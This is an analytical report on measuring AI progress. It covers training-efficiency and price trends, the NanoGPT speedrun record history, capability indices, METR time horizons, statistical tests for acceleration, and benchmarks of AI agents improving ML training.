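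Computation is the best of the three units for isolating the effect of better methods, because time also depends on the chips used, and money depends on chip prices and the seller's profit margin as well.

### Computation needed for training

Early estimates of algorithmic efficiency came from narrow tasks. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) collected performance records for problems such as chess and factoring large numbers. Grace found that the gains from better algorithms were typically 50 to 100 percent as large as those from faster hardware. If faster hardware doubled performance every two years, better algorithms alone would have doubled it every two to four years.

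In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained image-recognition models from different years until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. Matching it took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published results to separate the effects of algorithms, computation and data. Their central estimate was that better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months.

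For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability on a composite index and related it to training computation:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is the computation used to train it, *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. They then calculated *b* for the most capable models over time and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Better algorithms therefore added as much capability each year as multiplying the computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This means that reaching a fixed capability took about a sixth as much computation each year as the year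 before, a halving time of just under five months.

The estimate is very uncertain because *k* varied between generations. The first two generations of LLaMA implied annual reductions of about fivefold and fourfold, but LLaMA 3.1 implied a twentyfold reduction. With statistical error included, the range runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction a year, which is far too wide to show whether efficiency gains are speeding up.

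Ho and colleagues also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large models, because they had too little data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that it improves faster for large models. Gundlach's team trained models with and without particular innovations at several scales, and attributed most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. They could account for a total gain of about 6,900 times (2.2 times a year) for the largest models, but only about 155 times (1.6 times a year) for models trained with about 10¹⁸ operations.

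Estimates based on the largest language models probably overstate how quickly task-specific systems get cheaper to train, because many of these systems are small. Efficiency gains depend on scale, so if analysts measure them each year at the scale of that year's largest models, progress can also appear to accelerate simply because the models have grown.

### The price of a given score

Once a model exists, its users care about the price of running it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of difficult science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

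That fall, by a factor of 725, was unusually fast. Across the five benchmarks, the price of a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year. The yearly factor was 16 to 19 in mathematics and 7 to 10 in the games. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates the start of this trend to 2023, and Roodman and Bye say coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since November 2021. If so, the decline has been extremely fast but has not accelerated over those five years.

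These prices are for general-purpose models and can be a poor guide to the cost of a narrow task. For example, a dedicated chess program running on a phone already beats the best human players at almost no cost, regardless of the price of using a language model to play chess.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye found that the price initially fell 75-fold a year, but two years later it was falling 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. Models keep reaching new scores, whose prices then fall quickly, so the slowdown for each score doesn't mean that AI progress is slowing. But an analyst who tracked mostly old scores one year and mostly new ones the next would wrongly conclude that the decline in prices was accelerating.

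This may have affected an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which found that prices had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. The fastest falls had all come in the most recent year, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. A fairer test of acceleration would compare scores at the same age, for instance by checking whether prices fell more in the first year after a score was reached for scores from 2025 than for those from 2023.

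Better algorithms explain only part of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After using openly available models to limit the effect of competition and adjusting for cheaper hardware, it estimated that better algorithms alone lowered the price by a factor of about 3 a year. The rate also varies by benchmark. The paper cites another team's finding that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 a year on another.

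Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a much slower decline, based on about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model of constant quality roughly halved over a year, falling by 0.73 on a natural-log scale. Part of the difference from Epoch AI's result probably comes from measuring typical prices instead of the cheapest. If ten companies charge $1 and one of them cuts its price to 10 cents, the cheapest price falls by 90% but the average falls by only 9%.

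Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and their token use rose faster than the price per token fell. A company that moves its scan-reading product to the latest reasoning model might therefore save nothing, even though a model as good as its old one now costs much less. The quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated yearly price fall by 0.49, two thirds of the original figure.

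| Estimate | What stays fixed | Cost measured | Yearly reduction | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | Training computation | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on images | Training computation | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Quality of text prediction | Training computation | 1.6 times | 18 months |
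| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Quality of text prediction | Training computation | 2.2 times | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Score on a composite index | Training computation | 6 times | 5 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score | Price of running the model | 5 to 10 times | 4 to 5 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score | Cheapest price of running a model | 13 times | 3 months |
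| Zhu | Estimated model quality | Typical price per token | 2.1 times | 11 months |

The two studies of image recognition covered much the same years, yet one central estimate of the halving time is almost twice the other. Because differences in method alone can produce a gap that large, the shorter halving times in newer work don't establish that progress has accelerated. Detecting a change of pace requires a single record, measured the same way throughout.

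### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is close to such a record. In this public contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target is a loss of 3.28 or less on a fixed sample of web text. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave each actual next token. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27.

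*Modded-NanoGPT*, by the contest's founder, Keller Jordan (2024), lists the rules and the early records. Entrants may change the model's design and the training method, but not the stream of text it learns from. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target. In January 2025, one entrant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, by dividing the text into tokens differently. Jordan did not accept this as a record because it broke the rule against changing the text stream.

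The starting point, in May 2024, was the researcher Andrej Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By March 2026 the contest had logged 77 records, counting Karpathy's and a few that AI agents had helped to set, and the time was down to 1.43 minutes. That is a speedup of 45 / 1.43, or about 31 times, in 22 months, so

average doubling time of speed = 22 × ln 2 / ln(45 / 1.43) ≈ 4.4 months

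But the pace was very uneven. By 16 January 2025, less than eight months after the start, the record had already fallen to 2.992 minutes.

| Period | Record time | Speedup | Length | Doubling time of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.99 minutes | 15 times | 7.7 months | 2 months |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 2.99 to 1.43 minutes | 2.1 times | 14.3 months | 13 months |
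| Whole period | 45 to 1.43 minutes | 31 times | 22 months | 4.4 months |

Progress therefore slowed sharply after January 2025. A change in the timing rules that February added almost four seconds to the record time, but correcting for it shortens the later doubling time by less than half a month.

Records nevertheless became more frequent. Entrants set 19 in the first period (2.5 a month) and 57 in the second (4 a month). The average record cut the time by 13% in the first period and by only 1.3% in the second. Someone who counted only the records would have concluded that progress was speeding up.

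Much of the early speedup came from known techniques that the starting code lacked. The first improvement combined better settings with rotary embeddings, an established way to represent word order, and cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes. In October 2024, a package of changes, including two that other researchers had already used in language models, cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes. In November, a newly released software tool for handling attention, the step in which the model relates each word to earlier ones, helped cut it from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Updating the underlying software library had saved another minute. The main invention of this period was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes when it first appeared.

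Each of these techniques could produce a large gain only once. Entrants then had to find smaller savings or develop their own ideas, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements made in the second half of 2025 had not appeared anywhere outside the contest. The number of contributors also grew, from nine named on the contest's page in February 2025 to 36 by March 2026. Progress slowed even as more people took part, as the theory predicts when improvements get harder to find, although nobody recorded how many hours they worked.

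Most of the early gain came from better algorithmic efficiency. By early 2025, the model needed 0.73 billion tokens of text to reach the target, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's version. That cut of about 14-fold is almost as large as the 15-fold cut in time.

Progress also paused for part of the period after January 2025, which lengthened the average doubling time. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months, to 2 minutes 20 seconds. At that rate, speed doubles about every nine months. The rate was slightly faster from the autumn to March 2026, but still several times slower than in 2024.

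### The record since March 2026

Progress then sped up much more. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists 14 further records that together cut the time from 86 to 67.6 seconds. The next record cut it to 39.9 seconds by combining several changes, including a shallower model and less precise arithmetic. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds.

From March to October 2026, speed doubled about every 1.9 months, slightly faster than in the contest's first months. But without the last record, it doubled roughly every six months, still twice as fast as the average for the previous period. The pace fell in 2025 and rose in 2026, so a single average for the contest would not show either change.

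Brunborg's method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which earlier entries had left mostly idle. These processors build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, recording which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns during training how much weight to give them. This helps most with passages that recur only occasionally, such as quotations and stock phrases. On several passages that appeared one to five times in the table's source text, a model trained without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record-setting model.

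The new model meets the same target in large part by looking up text, so the result may not be fixed. The model could be worse than earlier ones at tasks where a lookup doesn't help. Its lookup table also draws on about 50 times as much text as the early 2025 record used for training. The method may be a valuable advance, but the fall from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds doesn't show that training the earlier kind of model became six times as efficient.

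Such short times also make the record more sensitive to rule changes. The February 2025 timing change added about four seconds, or 2%, to a three-minute run. An extra four seconds would lengthen a 6.7-second run by more than half.

### From the contest to other systems

Some of the contest's savings carry over to larger models. In October 2024, Jordan applied the contest's methods at that point to a model with 1.5 billion weights, twelve times as many as the contest's model. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5, while the contest's record for the small model was already at least 3.4 times as fast as its starting point. Jordan expects that some of the contest's techniques won't work at larger scales.

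Faster training also makes it easier for people who build small models to experiment. A developer with one such machine can test ten versions in an eight-hour day at 45 minutes a run, and more than 300 at 1.43 minutes a run.

Over a longer period, the cost seems to have fallen more slowly than the contest's average. Karpathy, in a note quoted by Willison (2026), calculated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 specialised chips for a week. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model with a higher score across 22 tests in about three hours for $73, partly by using methods from the speedrun. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, halving every nine months. Some of that fall came from cheaper computing, so better methods alone must have reduced the cost more slowly.

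## Fitted trends for general-purpose models on specific tasks

A single language model can now translate a contract, fix a bug and solve an exam problem, tasks that each used to need a separate system. Progress in general-purpose models is therefore also progress on many specific tasks, even when nobody builds a new system for them. These models also provide the best data for testing whether progress has sped up, because AI companies release many of them a year and researchers test them on dozens of shared benchmarks. The protein-folding contest, by comparison, produces one set of results every two years.

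### Joining benchmarks on one scale

A composite index avoids saturation by linking benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one of them. If models A and B have scores on an easy benchmark, and B and C have scores on a hard one, an analyst can compare A with C even though they have no benchmark in common.

Ho and colleagues, whose estimate of algorithmic efficiency relied on such an index, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

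score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, *C* − *D* is 0 and the predicted score is 50%.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set *D* to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The table gives both models' predicted scores on WinoGrande and on a harder, hypothetical benchmark.

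| Model | WinoGrande (*D* = 0, α = 1) | Invented benchmark (*D* = 2.5, α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (*C* = 1.60) | σ(1.60) = 83% | σ(−2.70) = 6% |
| GPT-5 (*C* = 2.65) | σ(2.65) = 93% | σ(0.45) = 61% |

The same difference in capability produces a gain of 10 percentage points on one test and 55 on the other. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities and difficulties by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not use release dates in the estimates, so the steady rise they found in the best models' capability comes from the scores alone.

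The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach with a different scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If scores on the index rise linearly over time, the odds of a correct answer on any given benchmark grow by a constant percentage each year.

A single score per model also hides differences between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images as well as text. The index therefore tracks average progress over the benchmarks it includes, which can speed up even when progress on a particular task, such as reading scans, does not.

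### METR's time horizon

METR uses a more intuitive scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. To estimate the time horizon, METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve relating its success rate to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour time horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes an expert five hours.

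Epoch AI lists METR time horizons of about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is a 54-fold increase in 32 months, or a doubling every 5.6 months. The longer trend from 2019 to 2025 was slower, with a doubling time of around seven months in METR's original data, according to its January revision of the task set (METR, 2026).

The time horizon estimates for recent models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of the tasks, leaving too few hard ones to estimate its limit precisely. METR had also measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

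The two scales mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that scores on their capability index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady gains on the index correspond roughly to a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate.

### Eight curves and a prediction contest

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure from WeirdML. WeirdML is a benchmark that scores the accuracy of programs that models write to classify data.

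Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways, in case the result depended on which models it included:

- only models that set a record when they came out;
- the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record;
- the best score to date on every day, which stays flat between records;
- the same daily series, but rising in a straight line from each record to the next.

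The last of these guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. The researchers then fitted eight curves to each version of the data. In the formulas below, *y* is the score, *t* is time and the other letters are numbers that the fit determines.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Changes with the type of model |
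| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises by less and less each year |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises in a way that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
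| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*) | Rises without limit as *t* approaches *t*₀ |

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict badly. Suppose an index stands at 100, 110 and 122 in three successive years. A quadratic passes exactly through all three points and predicts 136 for the fourth year. The best straight line misses each point slightly and predicts about 133. If the fourth score is 133, the line predicted better even though it fitted the earlier scores less closely.

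Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions. For the Capabilities Index, it first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured its error in predicting later scores. It then added one result at a time, refitting the curves and measuring their errors again, until it had used all the data. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. It also checked whether leaving out a single result, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first.

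### Three accelerations and an exception

Progress sped up on the Capabilities Index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On all three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast.

Several curves that bend steadily upward did nearly as well as the reasoning split, so the test is strong evidence that the pace rose but doesn't show exactly how. If the reasoning split is right, progress moved to a faster but constant pace, whereas an exponential curve would mean the pace is still rising.

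The three results also overlap, which makes them less convincing than three independent results would be. The same companies' models appear in all of them, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, contributes to both the mathematics index and the Capabilities Index. The reasoning split also had an advantage, because Epoch AI already knew roughly when reasoning models had arrived.

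A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that AI companies haven't trained their models for such tight limits. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, partly because of how companies train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. This requires a quick and reliable way to recognise success. A computer can test a program or compare a number with the known answer millions of times, but nobody can check a business plan or a choice of research topic that way. Benchmark designers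 also prefer answers that a computer can mark, so most of the tasks on record are ones that suit this training.

More recent results point to the same gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models perform less well on such tasks, but METR would need to test several generations of models to show whether progress on them has sped up.

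### Dating the change

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a breakpoint in the Capabilities Index without separating reasoning models from others. It used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a record. For each of 5,000 possible dates, the researchers fitted two lines that had to meet on that date, and they kept the date whose lines left the smallest errors.

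The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The index rose by about 8 points a year before then and 15 points a year afterwards. Two lines scored better than one on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity. To see how much the result depended on particular models, Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. In 90% of the repeats, the pace rose by a factor between 1.3 and 3.1, and the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024. It is therefore much more certain that the pace rose than when it rose.

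Reasoning models could still be the cause of the acceleration, even though the April 2024 breakpoint is five months before the first of them was released. The method required the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump, and this could make a jump in September look like a bend in the spring. Epoch AI's later trend lines illustrate this. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the line for other models. If the steeper reasoning line is extended backwards, it meets the other in about February 2024. METR's time horizon, on which the pace rose by 40%, had its breakpoint in October 2024, much closer to the release of the first reasoning models.

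Epoch AI updated the comparison in September 2026. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models from March 2023 to February 2025. The faster trend was close to linear. The record rose by 13.4 points in just under 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, then by another 12.5 points in about 10 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Both rates are about 15 points a year. Up to summer 2026, the data fit a single increase in pace better than a continuing acceleration.

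GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 then scored much higher, at 169 and 174 respectively, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. For 9 November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 was released, the September trend predicts a score of about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of that range.

From June to November the record rose by 11.5 points, or about 28 points a year, but that rate exaggerates the change. No model had set a record between early June and the end of August, so part of the later rise made up for the pause. Bogaart and colleagues call the latest score "just one data point". Epoch AI also changed its scoring method that autumn, though this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. A second acceleration may have begun, but it will take several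 more releases to tell.

### Workers' ratings of ordinary tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured progress on ordinary work by asking people to judge AI output in occupations they knew. The study started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote a realistic example of each task, with all the necessary information.

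The researchers gave these examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five responses to each example, without knowing that AI had written them. The ratings ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 meant a manager could use the response without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. The team threw out and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected, for instance when raters failed attention checks or gave nearly every response the same score.

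Across all models, 60% of responses were usable without edits. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. For tasks from five minutes to 24 hours long, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, a drop of 22% to 27% a year.

This is fast, but it looks modest beside METR's results. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the time horizon grew from 19 minutes to 2.3 hours. The worker study can also produce a dramatic figure of this kind, because the length of task that models could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues give less weight to that figure because of the way it depends on task length. Their model has the form

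ln(odds of success) = constant + *δ* × years − 0.27 × log₁₀(task length)

where *δ* (delta) is the yearly improvement. Doubling a task's length lowers the left side by 0.27 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.081. The published figures imply that *δ* is about 0.36, enough to offset 4.4 doublings a year, or one every 2.7 months. On METR's software and research tasks, success falls much faster with length, and the corresponding slope is 1.08 instead of 0.27. The same yearly improvement would then offset only 1.1 doublings, or one every 11 months.

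A short doubling time can therefore mean that models are improving quickly or merely that task length makes little difference to how often they succeed. Under the study's strictest standard, better than an average worker, task length doubled every 1.6 months, but the failure rate took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve.

The weak effect of task length also influences how automation spreads. On METR's tasks, a better model can nearly always succeed at tasks of a length where an earlier model nearly always failed. In the worker study, newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. With the second pattern, a company would see gradual gains across many tasks and few sudden breakthroughs.

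The study measured the pace of improvement but did not test whether that pace was rising. Its main model assumes that *δ* is constant. Separate estimates for each quarter stayed close to the steady trend, but the trend covers only six quarters, which could be too few to reveal a moderate change. The period also begins shortly before reasoning models appeared, so there is little earlier data to compare them with.

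The format may also have made progress look slower. The models could write at most 700 words and could not open files or ask questions, so gains in tool use would not have shown up. Some raters may have rejected work that others would have accepted, which would keep the failure rate above zero however good the models became. The newest model tested is also more than a year old.

Companies' own records raise similar doubts about long time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from Capabilities Index scores. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation from June to October 2026. Some gap in length is unsurprising because real work is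 messier than benchmark tasks. The slower growth matters more for the question of pace, though four months at one company is a small sample.

### Choosing a baseline

To say that progress has sped up, an analyst needs an earlier pace to compare it with. If the pace rises by 30% every year, after five years it is 3.7 times its starting level. But an analyst who compares each year only with the one before will get a ratio of 1.3 every time and may never raise an alarm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the baseline must cover a fixed past period.

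They propose that AI companies treat automated AI research as having crossed a safety threshold when progress runs at five times its baseline pace for at least three months. They calculate the ratio as

ratio = (rise in index score / time between models) / baseline pace

Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on the company's own version of the index in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on it 134 days earlier, so the score rose 16 points, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet between February 2024 and February 2025, a rate of 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.7, well below 5.

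The result depends heavily on the baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a reasoning model, so the baseline year already includes the jump that reasoning models brought. If the baseline were Epoch AI's 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, the ratio would be about 7 and Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold. That comparison is rough because Anthropic's index uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's, but the difference between 2.7 and 7 is still large.

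The right baseline depends on the question. A period that ends before September 2024 suits the question of whether reasoning models sped up progress. To test whether anything has sped it up since then, analysts should use a baseline from the reasoning era. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a period that spans the arrival of reasoning models, March 2024 to October 2025, and found that progress had since roughly doubled, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Analysts should choose the baseline period before they see the new results.

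### The same tests on yearly counts

Analysts could use these methods to check whether the number of new task-specific systems is accelerating. They would take logarithms of the yearly counts, fit several curves to the early years and see which best predicted the later years.

The FDA's list of AI devices is long enough to fit a simple trend. The table shows predictions from two straight lines fitted to the logarithms of the device counts, one using data from 2016 to 2022 and the other using only 2019 to 2022.

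| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from 2016–2022 | 291 | 420 | 606 |
| Prediction from 2019–2022 | 206 | 257 | 322 |
| Actual authorisations | 226 | 235 | 335 |

The longer line extends the rapid growth of the first few years and overshoots badly, while the shorter one comes within 10% in every year. This supports a slowdown around 2019 followed by steady growth, with no acceleration up to 2025. But the choice of 2019 benefits from hindsight, since the full series had already suggested a change around then. A stricter test would use a program to pick the breakpoint from only the counts up to 2022.

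This series has only ten yearly counts, which is too few to reliably distinguish between eight curves with three or four adjustable parameters each. Quarterly counts would give four times as many points, but each would be noisier.

Whether growth appears to have slowed also depends on the baseline. Growth from 2022 to 2025 matched that of 2019 to 2022 but was less than half that of 2016 to 2019.

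A breakpoint test can show when a series of counts changed, but not why. A record-keeping quirk, such as the single creation date Hugging Face gave its older models, would also produce a break.

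## Experiments and records on AI tools that build AI systems

Researchers can test whether AI speeds up development by giving it part of a developer's work and comparing its results with people's. They can also look for its effects in the records of real projects.

### Building a model for a set task

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, is the test closest to ordinary work on task-specific systems. It consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where organisations post a dataset and a prediction problem and competitors try to build the most accurate model. The tasks include recognising skin cancer in photographs and picking out whale calls in underwater recordings. For each contest, an AI agent receives the description and training data, then has 24 hours on a computer with one graphics chip to write the code, train a model and predict the answers for unseen test cases.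 The benchmark compares the agent's score with the contest's original leaderboard to determine whether it would have won a medal. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in contests with at least a thousand teams, and in the top 40% in the smallest contests.

In OpenAI's first tests, the best agent won a medal in 16.9% of the contests. It combined the o1-preview model with AIDE, a program that has a model draft solutions, test them and improve the most promising ones. When given eight attempts at each contest, it won at least one medal in 34.1%. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) reports that the agent ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56.4% by January 2026 under the same 24-hour limit. The medal rate had more than tripled in 15 months, and much stronger models have come out since.

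Kaggle contests usually stay open for weeks or months, so an agent that wins a medal in a day has probably saved much development time. Some of the agents' success could come from memory, because winners often post their solutions online, where AI companies gather training text. OpenAI rewrote the contest descriptions to make them harder to recognise and found that its GPT-4o model did about as well as before, but newer models may remember more. Many of the leaderboards are also years old, and the agents have tools that the original competitors lacked.

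A bigger limitation for judging pace is that the contest organisers have already collected and labelled the data and decided how to score the predictions. A hospital that wants an AI system to read scans for a rare disease has to arrange all of that first.

### Improving a training method

Harder tests ask an agent to improve something that experts have already refined. Several use the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned its early records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the program behind one record and tried to match the speed of the next. In some runs it also received hints about the next record-holder's changes, in the form of pseudocode, a plain description or a short mock paper. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent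 recovered:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

Without hints, none of the four models that Zhao and colleagues tested, which included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. If people had cut the record from 300 to 240 seconds, for example, an agent that recovered 20% would have reached 288. Hints helped, but the agents still struggled to reproduce the changes, and they tended to do worse on later records. The solutions were already public, so if the models remembered any of them, that could only have raised the scores. The main weakness of these results is that the models date from spring 2025 or earlier. On NanoGPT-Bench, another test that uses the speedrun, agents recovered 9.3% of human progress.

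Such percentages leave out cost, and an agent that recovered a tenth of the progress for a hundredth of the money would still be very useful. In July 2026, METR therefore compared what agents and people achieve with the same budget. Two of the speedrun's most active contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record, then scaled up its estimates because they were too low for those six. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR put the human cost at roughly $2,500 per 1%.

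These estimates also help explain why the speedrun slowed after January 2025. Before then, contributors were mostly importing known techniques, and a 1% gain cost only about $200 of their time. The cost was much higher afterwards, but it stayed roughly level as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The estimated hours therefore give little sign that original improvements were getting harder to find over that range, though METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

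METR then let six AI models work alone for up to five days each, starting from a March 2026 record of 85.6 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000, including the use of 32 chips for experiments. People would be expected to gain about 4% for the same money. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs.

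METR calls the budget at which people overtake an agent its expenditure horizon. An agent usually finds some cheap improvements early and then stalls, so it can beat people on a small budget and lose on a large one. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
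| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

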